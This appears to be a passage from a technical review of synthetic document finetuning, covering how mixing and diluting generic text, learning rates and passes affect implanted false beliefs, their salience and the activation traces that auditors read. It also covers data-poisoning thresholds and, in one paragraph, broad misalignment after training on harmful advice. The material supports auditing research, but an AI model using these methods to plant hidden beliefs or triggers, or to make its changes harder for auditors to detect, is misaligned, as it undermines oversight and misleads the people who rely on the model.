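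Slocum and colleagues also tried replacing the synthetic documents with synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant, mixed 1:1 with samples from UltraChat, a public set of conversations. This kept salience low and belief fairly high. It does not show the effect of adding a few conversations to a set of documents, because the test also replaced the synthetic documents. Training only on conversations is also less like pretraining, where claims mostly appear in articles and forum posts, not in the model's own answers.

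If a researcher adds conversations with answers written by a different model, the target model learns that model's style as well as when to end its responses. Sampling the answers from the target model before fine-tuning would avoid most of this change in style, but it requires generating new answers.

Researchers generally shuffle the two kinds of text together, which lets the generic text counteract the shift throughout training. If all the generic text came first, nothing would oppose the shift as it formed. If it came last, the experiment would test how well the implanted belief survives further training, and the later text could weaken that belief along with the shift.

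Generic documents do not have to appear in every batch. Slocum and colleagues usually train on batches of eight documents. In a shuffled 1:1 mixture of synthetic and generic documents, only about one batch in 256 would contain no generic text. With ten synthetic documents for each generic one, about 47% of batches would contain none, but training would rarely go more than a few batches without any.

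Ratios also depend on whether one counts documents or tokens. Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents average about 500 tokens, and the Apollo researchers' average about 2,100. Pairing each of the longer documents with a 500-token web page would give a 1:1 ratio by documents, but 81% of the tokens would be synthetic.

### The effect on activation traces

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* has the most detailed test of mixing. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents in every run and added increasing amounts of C4, up to 80,000 samples, or two for each synthetic document. They used three small models, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. For each run they measured belief in the false facts and tried to identify the training topic from the average activation difference, both by turning it into tokens and by steering with it.

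It is unclear how many implanted topics the results cover. The paper's text lists three: cake baking, a Kansas vote on abortion and a drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The caption to the same results gives five.

A ratio of 1:0.1, or 4,000 generic samples, was enough to make the traces much less readable. In Qwen and Gemma, the traces kept fading as the researchers added more text, although some tokens related to the subject remained in Qwen at every ratio. At 1:2, steering was close to its baseline in all three models. The researchers also gave the readings to their investigator agents, and at 1:1 no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the general topic.

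Belief in the false facts also fell, by a fairly small amount in Qwen and Gemma but sharply in Llama, where the trace had dropped to baseline at 1:0.1. The Llama result is hard to interpret because a model that has learned less from the documents should also have a weaker trace. Alternatively, some of the original belief score may have depended on the constant push. A model pushed towards its training documents in every context will tend to answer questions in their terms, so removing the push would lower the score even if the model had learned the facts equally well.

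Part of the steering result may come from how the researchers scored it. They measured how similar the steered text was to the fine-tuning data. In their results, the fine-tuning data becomes less similar to itself as the ratio rises, which implies that this set included the C4 samples. If they compared the steered text with the same mixed set, its score would have fallen somewhat even if the model had not changed, because two thirds of the comparison texts at 1:2 would be arbitrary web pages. The token readings and the agents' grades do not have this problem, and they also show a large reduction.

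Longer training may explain some of the reduction, since a model at 1:2 trains for three times as many steps as the unmixed one. It probably doesn't explain the first large drop, because a ratio of 1:0.1 makes the run only a tenth longer.

A follow-up test supports the proposed mechanism. Minder and colleagues found that undoing the fine-tuning along the direction of the trace raised the loss on the synthetic documents less in the mixed models than in the unmixed ones. The mixed models therefore relied less on the trace, as we would expect if they had learned to recognise the subject from context. They also tried concept ablation, which removes chosen directions from the model's activations during fine-tuning, but it did little to reduce the traces.

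They recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible while keeping the implant effective. They also warn that narrow training may leave other traces even after this bias is removed.

### The effect on unprompted mentions

Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe mixes 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 web documents from C4 and puts a tag before each synthetic document. To find out what each part contributes, they trained models on the synthetic documents alone, with web text, and with both web text and the tag.

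They tested these models on three sets of questions. For the false history of the drug Relyvrio, a closely related question asked how the FDA evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases, and a distantly related one asked about careers in healthcare policy. The third set had unrelated requests containing words chosen to trigger a mention of the topic, such as one for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Any mention of Relyvrio or the committee vote on it counted toward the score, whether or not the model repeated the false version, so the score measures salience rather than belief.

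Models trained on the synthetic documents alone mentioned the subject much more often than the original model did. Adding web text reduced this, especially on questions less related to the subject, and adding the tag reduced it further. The larger effect of web text on those questions is consistent with how it works, since training on web text penalises mentioning the subject where it is irrelevant but does little to discourage it in closely related conversations. Even with both measures, the models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training.

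The web text was still useful when the tag was present, since removing the web text from the full recipe increased salience again.

Slocum and colleagues also told the models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked what it was. The models seldom identified it in a single answer, but they did better over a four-turn conversation in which a second model, which did not know the answer, helped them work it out. For some facts, a model trained on the synthetic documents alone could identify the false information this way. Mixing in web text made this less common, and the tag almost eliminated it.

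The unmixed models were apparently reporting whatever was most prominent, regardless of whether they treated it as true. They named the implanted fact about as often when the researchers told them that the new information was true, so their answers are not good evidence that they partly recognized the fact as false.

Slocum and colleagues report that neither web text nor the tag strongly affected how deeply the models believed the implanted facts. Their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, is far larger than the Llama model whose belief fell in Minder and colleagues' experiment. Model size may explain the difference, but the two groups of runs also used different facts, and Slocum and colleagues had developed their method on the 70B model.

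### Leaving the generic text out

The lower salience is sometimes a disadvantage. The Apollo researchers left the web text out of some runs so that their models would use the implanted facts during evaluations. They advise using web text if the fact should be subtle, and considering leaving it out if the model needs to act on the fact.

They also cite Slocum and colleagues as finding that an implanted fact could be easier to recognise as false without mixing. That reading is doubtful because the models named the fact just as readily when told it was true.

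Leaving out web text may reduce a model's general ability. When a reader asked, the Apollo researchers tested some of their SDF models on instruction following and general knowledge and found that performance had fallen. They had not been tracking these scores because they were studying changes in behaviour. The missing web text is only one possible cause, since the models had also been trained on plain documents after post-training.

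In a study of where dispositions come from, the decision to mix in web text affects what the experiment can show. Models often fail to use information in a task even when they have read it many times during pretraining. If an implanted fact has no effect on behaviour in a well-mixed run, the same fact in a pretraining corpus may have no effect either. Removing web text until the model acts on the fact instead tests what the model would do if the fact were always salient. Running both versions would be informative, because a disposition that appears only in the unmixed run probably depends on concentrated training.

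### Whether mixing only weakens the implant

Training on fewer synthetic documents also reduces the side effects, but it weakens the implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues found that cutting the number from 40,000 to 8,000 strongly reduced unprompted mentions and also reduced belief. If mixing had the same drawback, there would be no reason to do the extra training it requires.

Another of their experiments suggests that it does not. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on six implanted facts and measured how much of the subject they could read from its activations on 2,000 samples of web text. As they reduced the number of synthetic documents, this trace and the model's belief in the facts weakened together. When they instead kept the number at 8,000 and added pretraining text, the trace weakened while belief held up. The main drawback they mention is the additional compute.

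This is the best evidence that mixing has an effect that using a smaller synthetic set does not, though it comes from one small model. Minder and colleagues' results for Qwen and Gemma support the same conclusion, since the traces fell much more than belief did. Neither experiment adjusted the training so that the mixed and unmixed models expressed the implant equally strongly.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did make that adjustment in *The Model Organism Lottery*, and their results are less favourable to mixing. They studied whether model organisms are unrealistically easy to interpret, and whether this depends on the training method. They installed three harmless behaviours in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian dishes whenever food came up, and mentioning submarines in any military context.

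For each behaviour, they trained a finished model in three ways: SDF; transcript distillation, which trains on example conversations that show the behaviour; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. They ran each method without mixing and with a 1:1 mixture, using C4 for SDF and ordinary assistant data for the other two.

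To match the models, Szablewski and colleagues measured the share of answers that showed the behaviour on prompts meant to trigger it, then adjusted the learning rate and amount of training data until the shares were similar. On separate test prompts, all versions of a behaviour came within 6 percentage points of a common reference model, except that the OLMo SDF models expressed the baking facts slightly less. They also made sure that the behaviour was rare on unrelated prompts, where it occurred in 0.14% of answers on average and in no more than 1% for any model trained by these methods.

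Their main test used an activation oracle, a language model that has learned to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator model that did not know the behaviour questioned the oracle about activations from prompts that would not trigger it, and the score was how often the investigator identified the behaviour. There were eight comparisons of mixed and unmixed OLMo models:

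| Behaviour | Methods compared, each mixed and unmixed |
|---|---|
| Baking facts | SDF, transcript distillation, DPO |
| Italian food | SDF, transcript distillation, DPO |
| Submarines | transcript distillation, DPO |

Mixing substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of the eight cases, substantially raised it in two, and made essentially no difference in the other four. Szablewski and colleagues left out SDF for the submarine behaviour because the investigator could partly guess the behaviour from the SDF models' ordinary output, so any success with their activations would have been hard to interpret.

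They also read the activations with the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into the tokens it makes most likely, much like the token readings that Minder and colleagues used. Many of its results were no better than noise. In the rest, mixed models tended to be moderately harder to read. They also tried steering, but the results were too sparse to support a conclusion.

These results do not simply overturn the earlier ones. Only two of the eight oracle comparisons involve SDF. The other six involve training on conversations or preferences, where the unmixed data may already be more varied. The baking behaviour was generally hard to read in these models, so there was little room for mixing to make it harder. The logit lens, the method closest to Minder and colleagues' measurement, gave results that lean in the same direction as theirs.

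The way Szablewski and colleagues selected their models may also have reduced the benefit of mixing. They tuned the unmixed models so that the behaviour hardly ever appeared on unrelated prompts. Ordinary unmixed SDF often fails that standard, and mixing is meant to correct that. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether mixing reduces unprompted mentions, because the unmixed models produced almost none.

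The two studies also collected activations on different kinds of text. Minder and colleagues mixed in web text and then looked for the trace on pretraining text. Szablewski and colleagues mixed web text into their SDF runs but collected the activations for steering and the logit lens from conversations. If mixing in web text suppresses the shift mainly on web text, Minder and colleagues' procedure would show a larger benefit. This explanation can't account for the results of the other two methods, where both the added data and the test data were conversations. Measuring the trace on both kinds of text in the same mixed SDF model would test this explanation directly.

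Matching how strongly the models express the implanted behaviour probably matters too. If mixing weakens an implant, the researcher has to train longer or at a higher learning rate to restore it, and the extra training may bring back some of the trace. The earlier experiments did not match strength, so they would not have detected this. The evidence so far suggests that mixing reduces stray mentions and the constant shift, but it does not show that a mixed model is harder to interpret than an unmixed one that expresses the implant equally well.

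The order of the training data does not seem to explain the variation. Szablewski and colleagues retrained their OLMo baking models with two other shuffles of the training set, and the scores hardly changed. The source of the data mattered much more. Models taught the submarine behaviour with newly generated synthetic data were consistently harder to read than models taught it at the same strength with examples from existing datasets, though the size of the difference varied.

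Two other changes to the training also lowered readability more dependably than mixing did. In the first, the researchers repeated OLMo's original DPO stage with part of its data altered to fit the behaviour. These models had the lowest or second-lowest scores with the oracle and with steering for essentially every behaviour, on both base models. Like mixing, this method surrounds the relevant examples with a large amount of other data, but that data comes from the model's real training set, and the model learns the behaviour during post-training instead of after it.

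The second change was to train a fresh model, the student, on answers from a teacher model that already had the behaviour and always had a different base model. The oracle identified the behaviour in 16.3% of cases for students, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models of the same architecture. Adding unrelated data to the students' training again had inconsistent effects. It lowered the oracle's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on average when the teacher had learned from transcripts, raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned through SDF, and made little difference when it had learned through DPO.

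Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students are harder to read because they learn the behaviour from answers in the teacher's ordinary style and never see the unnatural text used to train the teacher. If so, mixing has a limit for SDF, because web text discourages the model from applying the style and subject of the synthetic documents everywhere but leaves the documents as uniform as before. Distillation avoids this problem only by removing the documents, so a distilled model may be a good test for auditors but cannot show what effect those documents would have had in pretraining.

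## Choosing how far to dilute the synthetic documents

Most of the SDF runs described so far add at most two generic documents for each synthetic one, so synthetic text makes up about a third or more of the training tokens. In a pretraining corpus, the same documents would be many thousands of times rarer. How much further researchers need to dilute the documents depends on what makes a model learn a claim, and the evidence on that conflicts.

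### The cost of dilution

For example, a corpus of 40,000 synthetic documents of 500 tokens each contains 20 million tokens. We assume that the generic documents are the same length. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, or about $4.8 \times 10^{10}$ per token for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Run | Synthetic share | Tokens in the run | Operations | Average distance between synthetic documents |
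|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 mixture | 50% | 40 million | $1.9 \times 10^{18}$ | 1,000 tokens |
| Diluted to 1% | 1% | 2 billion | $9.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 50,000 tokens |
| Diluted to 0.1% | 0.1% | 20 billion | $9.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 500,000 tokens |
| Pretraining | 2 in a million | 10 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 250 million tokens |

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens in about 20,000 H100-hours, or roughly $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second per processor. At that speed, one processor would finish the 1:1 run in under two hours, the 1% run in three and a half days and the 0.1% run in five weeks, while the pretraining run would take about 420,000 processor-hours. Training only an adapter takes somewhat less compute.

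With eight documents per batch, the 1:1 run has an average of four synthetic documents in each batch. The 1% run has one every 12.5 batches on average, and the 0.1% run has one every 125. Pretraining batches are much larger. At 4 million tokens per batch, one of the 40,000 synthetic documents would appear about every 62 batches. That interval is between those of the 1% and 0.1% runs, even though the synthetic share is 500 times lower than in the 0.1% run. The updates are not comparable, however, because a synthetic document makes up an eighth of the text in a small batch but only one part in 8,000 of a pretraining batch.

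### Share, count and spacing

The 1:1 run and the 1% run contain the same 40,000 documents. Dilution should weaken the implant if learning depends on the documents' share of the training text, but not if it depends on their number. Spacing is harder to separate from share, because in a well-shuffled run the average distance between documents is their length divided by their share. Spacing can vary independently of share only when the documents cluster or the batch size changes.

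Studies of finished models show that exposure to a fact matters, but not whether the effect comes from the number of documents that mention it or from their share of the corpus. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports that models answer a factual question more accurately when more of their pretraining documents mention the entities in both the question and its answer. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall in an OLMo model after about 1.7 trillion tokens. Number and share are hard to separate within a single corpus, because a fact that appears in twice as many documents also has about twice the share.

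Research on data poisoning, where an attacker plants documents in a model's training data, suggests that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About the same number of planted documents, in the hundreds, taught every model an unwanted response to a trigger phrase, even though the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The number also mattered more than the share in fine-tuning.

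Larger models learn from fewer examples, so the growth in model size could have offset some of the dilution. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this by training their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, with similar results, but that covers only a fourfold range. A response to an artificial trigger may also be unusually easy to preserve, because ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger and so training on it does little to weaken the response. Plenty of ordinary text discusses baking or drug approval, and training on it could weaken what synthetic documents teach about those subjects.

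Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found in *Hubble* that dilution weakens learning when model size and the number of insertions are fixed. They inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating each text up to 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. At the same number of repetitions, 8-billion-parameter models trained on the larger corpus memorised the texts less well on nearly all tasks.

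The two results may differ partly because the researchers measured success differently. By the end of training, Souly and colleagues' models were far above the level that counted as a successful attack, so the attack could have weakened moderately without being noticed. Wei and colleagues used graded measures, such as the model's loss on each inserted text. The same problem can arise in SDF, because a model that accepts nearly every implanted claim at 1:1 could learn much less at 10% and still score close to the maximum.

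Spacing also seems to have a separate effect. Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more planted documents in total when many were packed into each batch. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include the material, but leave this for further research. Common SDF recipes pack synthetic documents very densely into batches. In the running example, the 1:1 run makes about 10,000 updates that include a synthetic document, while the 1% run makes nearly 39,000 because its synthetic documents seldom share a batch. If the explanation carries over to SDF, some dilution could make each document more effective.

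At the other extreme, long gaps allow the model to forget. When Wei and colleagues inserted their texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. For this reason, *When to Review* (2026) treats continued pretraining as a scheduling problem. Its method replays the examples that the model retains poorly, and for the larger of two models it preserved general ability better than uniform replay did. This helps to keep knowledge but imitates pretraining poorly, because the order of pretraining documents doesn't depend on what the model has forgotten.

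### Thresholds

Learning can also fail almost completely when synthetic documents are too small a share of the training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) generated 320,000 short biographies of invented people, each with five attributes such as birth city and employer. They mixed these with FineWeb-Edu and trained a model with 70 million parameters from scratch on 32 billion tokens. When the biographies were 10% to 25% of the tokens, the model recalled almost none of the attributes. Recall began to rise steadily only above 30%.

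Training for longer barely helped. Gu and colleagues extended the run at a 20% share to 512 billion tokens, and recall was still near zero even though the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training allocates it to whatever lowers the loss most. Let $r$ be the share of biographies in the training text and $p$ the frequency of a single fact within the biographies. A unit of capacity spent on the facts lowers the loss in proportion to $rp$. The same unit spent on web text lowers it by $(1-r)\left(-F'(M)\right)$, where $F(M)$ is the lowest loss on web text that a model of capacity $M$ can reach. The model learns the facts only when

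$$rp > (1-r)\left(-F'(M)\right).$$

Loss on web text falls roughly as a power of model size, $F(M) = C + A M^{-\alpha}$, so extra capacity is worth less to a larger model. For a small $r$, the frequency at which a fact becomes worth learning is therefore

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of about 1.28 and measured 1.15. With the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

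This threshold applies to each fact separately. In a run with 1.28 million biographies and a 410-million-parameter model, keeping only half of the biographies raised recall from near zero to 37%, because each remaining biography appeared more often. Keeping 62.5% of them left recall near zero.

SDF usually teaches a few key facts, so its documents are much more concentrated on each fact than the biographies were. At the 30% threshold, each of the 320,000 biographies took up about one token in a million. The running example's documents take up two tokens in a million of the pretraining run, all on one claim. Extending the measured trend from 70 million to 8 billion parameters lowers the threshold by a factor of about 235, to around four tokens in a billion. This rough extrapolation suggests that an 8-billion-parameter model could learn the claim from pretraining at two tokens in a million,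 and that a 1% mixture is far above the threshold for simple recall.

That estimate may not apply to a short SDF run, because the theory assumes a model that has trained long enough to use its capacity well. A disposition may also be harder to learn than a fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that small models trained on synthetic data never learned the correct method for comparing two entities when the density of relevant examples was below a critical level. Among the open OLMo-2 models, the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned it from natural pretraining text. The 13-billion version learned it after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion. A disposition that disappears under dilution in a small model might therefore survive in a larger one.

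### What a realistic ratio could mean

A mixture could be realistic by matching a natural topic's share of a pretraining corpus, the number of documents about that topic, or the proportion of text within its domain that supports the claim. These criteria lead to very different training sets.

The share of ordinary training data that covers a topic varies widely with the topic's breadth. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to find text about AI, including fictional machines, and it flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data and 7.88% of their mid-training data. Gu and colleagues note that all of Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's training tokens. In a 1:1 SDF run, documents about a single claim make up half the data, which is over five times the share the blocklist flagged for the whole subject of AI and over 500 times Wikipedia's share.

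Matching the number of documents makes more sense if the count determines recall. But researchers usually choose the number that implants a claim reliably, without estimating how many documents a real corpus would contain. That number differs between recipes. For example, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used 10,000 documents for each of its SDF models, a quarter of the number in the running example.

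A fair count of documents would also consider how often they state the claim, because synthetic documents usually state it directly, while a natural document may mention it once in passing. Gu and colleagues tested the effect of more compact statements using real Wikipedia biographies. They added one-line summaries of each person's name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the overall share of biographical text at 10%. Summaries amounting to a tenth of the original biographies' tokens quadrupled the number of facts learned. Wording can matter too. Slocum and colleagues found that replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat reduced belief.

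Neither the share nor the count of synthetic documents measures how common competing claims are. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on mixtures of correct answers and false answers that were consistent with each other. The models preferred the false answer in 72% of test pairs when 60% of the examples were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. Their preference therefore depended on which answer was more common among examples of the same kind.

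In an SDF run, generic web pages do little to balance the synthetic documents, because few of them discuss the same subject. Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs, by contrast, used about 1% synthetic text alongside a lot of natural text about AI, the subject of their synthetic documents. If the blocklist's figure is roughly right, they combined 5 billion synthetic tokens with about 46 billion natural tokens about AI, so about 10% of the text on that subject was synthetic.

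The targets can be far apart. For example, an obscure medical dispute might appear in 2,000 documents of 500 tokens each in a 10-trillion-token corpus, with 200 of those documents supporting the claim under study. The table shows what a 2-billion-token run would need to match each property.

| Property to match | Value in the natural corpus | What the 2-billion-token run would need | Value in the 1:1 example |
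|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 1 in 100 million | 20 tokens, less than one document | 50% |
| Number of supporting documents | 200 | 200 documents, or 0.005% of tokens | 40,000 |
| Support within the subject | 10% | 360,000 other documents on the dispute, if it keeps all 40,000 synthetic ones | nearly 100% |

The 1:1 recipe doesn't match pretraining on count, share or support within the domain, though it could match the count for a much more widely discussed claim by coincidence. Matching the share is impractical for an obscure subject, because a training run of affordable length could include almost no documents about it. The count is a more useful target for a little-known fact that nobody disputes. For a contested claim, or a disposition the model might learn from text about AI, researchers should also match the support within the domain by writing or collecting documents that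 disagree.

Moving the documents to an earlier stage of training still leaves open how far to dilute them, since Nutter and colleagues still used a 1:1 mixture for their mid-trained reference model.

### Measuring the effect of dilution

No single ratio is realistic in every sense, so researchers can measure how the result changes as they add generic text. They keep the synthetic documents fixed and increase the dilution until implant strength starts to fall. In the running example, synthetic shares of 50%, 10% and 1% require totals of 40 million, 200 million and 2 billion training tokens. The three runs together take about $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, and the 1% run accounts for nearly 90% of that, so there is little reason to skip the other two.

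A test that the 1:1 model nearly always passes can miss a small decline in implant strength. Harder questions or a continuous score, such as the probability the model gives to the implanted answer, would show the decline earlier. Measuring unprompted mentions in the same runs shows whether dilution reduces salience faster than it weakens the implant.

Adding text changes the length of the run as well as the share. Three runs are enough for a first attempt at separating the share from the count:

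| Run | Synthetic documents | Tokens in the run | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 200 million | 10% |
| B | 4,000 | 20 million | 10% |
| C | 4,000 | 200 million | 1% |

Runs A and B have the same share but different counts, and runs B and C have the same count but different shares. If C matches B and both are weaker than A, the count probably matters more. The runs in each of these pairs also differ in length. A and C are equally long, so comparing them shows the effect of having fewer synthetic documents in a run of fixed length. All three runs should use the same batch size. This becomes awkward at very low shares, because running the full corpus at a 0.1% share in batches of eight would take 5 million updates, twice as many as the 10-trillion-token pretraining run.

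Random insertion also makes the number of exposures vary, and the variation is proportionally larger when the target is small. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), random insertion with a target of 1,000 exposures produced an average of about 1,012, with a standard deviation of 32. With a target of 20, the standard deviation was 5, about a quarter of the average. Researchers who insert documents at random should therefore report how many the model actually saw, especially for key facts that only a few documents mention.

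The best use of the resulting curve depends on the model's purpose. For an auditing exercise, it is reasonable to choose the greatest dilution at which the implant survives, much as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends. In a study of where a disposition comes from, the runs in which it weakens are part of the finding. Reporting only a mixture chosen for its strong implant would hide that the disposition disappears at lower shares of synthetic documents.

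Minder and colleagues studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice. Mixing unrelated conversations into the training data made the misalignment slightly less common for some kinds of advice but did not eliminate it. They concluded that narrow training on harmful data did not fully explain the misalignment. The models were trained on conversations, so the result does not directly apply to synthetic documents.

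Extending such a curve far beyond the shares tested is risky. In Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter models, the training needed to reach a given level of recall grew in proportion to $1/r$ at first, then much faster as $r$ fell. A power law fitted to shares of 30% and above underestimated the training needed at 25% by a factor of almost three. Equal implant strength at 50% and 1% is good evidence that the implant does not need a dense training set. But the pretraining share in the running example is another 5,000 times lower, and an SDF experiment of practical length cannot test it directly.

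## Setting the learning rate and the number of passes

The learning rate and the number of passes through the documents both affect how strongly the model takes up the claim and how much else about the model changes. Learning rates in published SDF recipes differ by as much as fiftyfold. Most recipes make a single pass, though repeated passes sometimes improve recall.

### How far a run can move the weights

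In the simplest kind of training, each update moves the weights $\theta$ against the gradient $g_t$, the direction in which the loss on the current batch rises fastest. The learning rate $\eta_t$ scales the step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t.$$

SDF runs commonly use a variant called AdamW, which keeps a running average $m_t$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v_t$, of its square. Leaving out some small corrections, its update is

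$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}.$$

The fraction normally lies between −1 and 1, so the learning rate is roughly the furthest a weight can move in one update, whether the gradient is large or small. The sum of the learning rates over a run, $S = \sum_t \eta_t$, is a rough upper limit on how far any weight can move in total. The actual distance is usually much shorter because successive updates partly cancel.

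The sum $S$ is a better guide to a run than its peak rate. A typical run in *Propensities Please* makes 50 updates at a constant $5 \times 10^{-4}$, so $S = 0.025$. The Apollo researchers' standard run has a peak rate 14 times lower, but it makes 1,200 updates, from 9,600 documents in batches of eight. Its rate averages about half the peak, so $S = 0.021$. The two recipes therefore let the weights move by almost the same amount, which fits the claim in *Propensities Please* that exact settings matter little when total weight movement is constant. The run in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* makes about 41,000 updates with a peak rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, so its $S$ is about 1, roughly 40 times larger than in the other two.

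The schedule determines how this movement is spread over the run. On the first update, the running averages contain only one batch, and after AdamW's standard correction the fraction is 1 or −1 for almost every weight. Almost every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate, based on only a few documents. A warm-up keeps the rate low until the averages are more reliable. The Apollo researchers warm up over 300 updates, a quarter of their standard run, while the evaluation-awareness run warms up over 3% of its length.

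After the warm-up, many runs lower the rate along a cosine curve,

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of updates. A constant schedule with the same peak allows twice the total movement, and its last documents change the model as much as its first. Decay also affects what a second pass contributes. The Llama 3.1 8B model in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) went through its documents twice under cosine decay. If the rate fell to zero by the end, the second pass accounted for only about 18% of the summed rate. The paper still warns that synthetic data may be more salient because the model learns it last.

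### Why raising the rate again causes forgetting

Pretraining and post-training usually end with a learning rate close to zero. While the rate is high, differences between batches keep pushing the weights away from their best values. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, this adds about $\eta\sigma^2/4$ to the loss for a single weight near the minimum of its loss, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient between batches. Lowering the rate removes most of this extra loss, but raising it again brings the loss back, even if the new text is of the same kind as the old.

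Training on different text adds a second source of forgetting. Suppose an SDF run shifts the weights by $\Delta$ from a point that minimised the loss on earlier text. For small shifts,

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + g^{\top}\Delta, \qquad L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H \Delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient on the new text and $H$ describes how sharply the old loss curves. The benefit grows in proportion to the shift and the harm grows with its square, so halving the shift halves the benefit but cuts the harm to a quarter. Real assistants are not exactly at such a minimum, but this is the basic argument for a low rate.

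A low learning rate limits the damage to a model that has already finished training. It does not imitate pretraining, where peak rates of around $10^{-4}$ for all the weights are common. The damage is much less of a problem when the run starts from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decayed.

### Comparing adapters with full-weight training

The same learning rate has different effects when training an adapter and when training a whole model. An adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ by $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a constant the researcher chooses. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ filled with small random numbers.

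In full-weight training, the first AdamW update at rate $\eta$ changes each entry of $W$ by about $\eta$. In adapter training it changes each entry of $B$ by about $\eta$, and the effect on $W$ depends on $A$. For a matrix with 5,000 inputs, the usual starting entries of $A$ are about 0.008 in size. At rank 64, a typical entry of $W$ therefore changes by roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{r} \times \sqrt{64} \times 0.008\,\eta \approx 0.065\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\eta.$$

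With $\alpha = r$, this is about a fifteenth of the change in full-weight training. The ratio then shifts as $A$ and $B$ change.

Even two adapter learning rates can be hard to compare. The runs in *Alignment midtraining for animals* and the evaluation-awareness paper both use a peak rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, but $\alpha/r$ is 0.25 in the first and 2 in the second. Rank also matters. When Nutter and colleagues raised it from 64 to 256 for one behaviour, the SDF model's drop on GPQA-Diamond grew from 3.3 to 7.3 points, and its drop on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, grew from 2 to 7 points.

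| Source | Model | Weights trained | Peak rate and schedule | Synthetic documents and passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | open-weight models | adapter, rank 64 | $10^{-5}$ | 40,000, one pass |
| Apollo researchers | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | adapter, rank 32 | $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$, 300-update warm-up, cosine decay | about 9,600 in batches of 8, one pass |
| *Propensities Please* | models on the Tinker training service | adapter, rank 32 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$, constant | 1,000 in batches of 16, one pass |
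| *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* | Qwen3.5-27B | adapter, rank 64 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 3% warm-up, cosine decay | 164,470 in batches of 4, one pass |
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | Llama 3.1 8B, base | adapter, rank 128 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$, cosine decay | batches of 16, two passes |
| Nutter and colleagues, false facts | Qwen3-14B | adapter, rank 32 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$, linear decay, no warm-up | 10,000 with 10,000 other texts, in batches of 32, one pass |
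| Nutter and colleagues, animal welfare | Qwen3-14B with their own post-training | all | $10^{-5}$, constant | 39,989 in batches of 8, one pass |

### What a lower rate protects

The animal-welfare run in the last row almost eliminated the model's ability to solve grade-school mathematics problems. Nutter and colleagues repeated it at three lower learning rates. The behaviour score measures how strongly the model shows the implanted concern for animals, and the mathematics score is the percentage of 200 problems it solved.

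| Learning rate | Behaviour score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Before SDF | 29 | 82 |
| $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 56.7 | 87 |
| $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 53.7 | 60 |
| $7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 55.8 | 13 |
| $10^{-5}$, first run | 69.1 | 4 |
| $10^{-5}$, second run | 62.6 | 2 |

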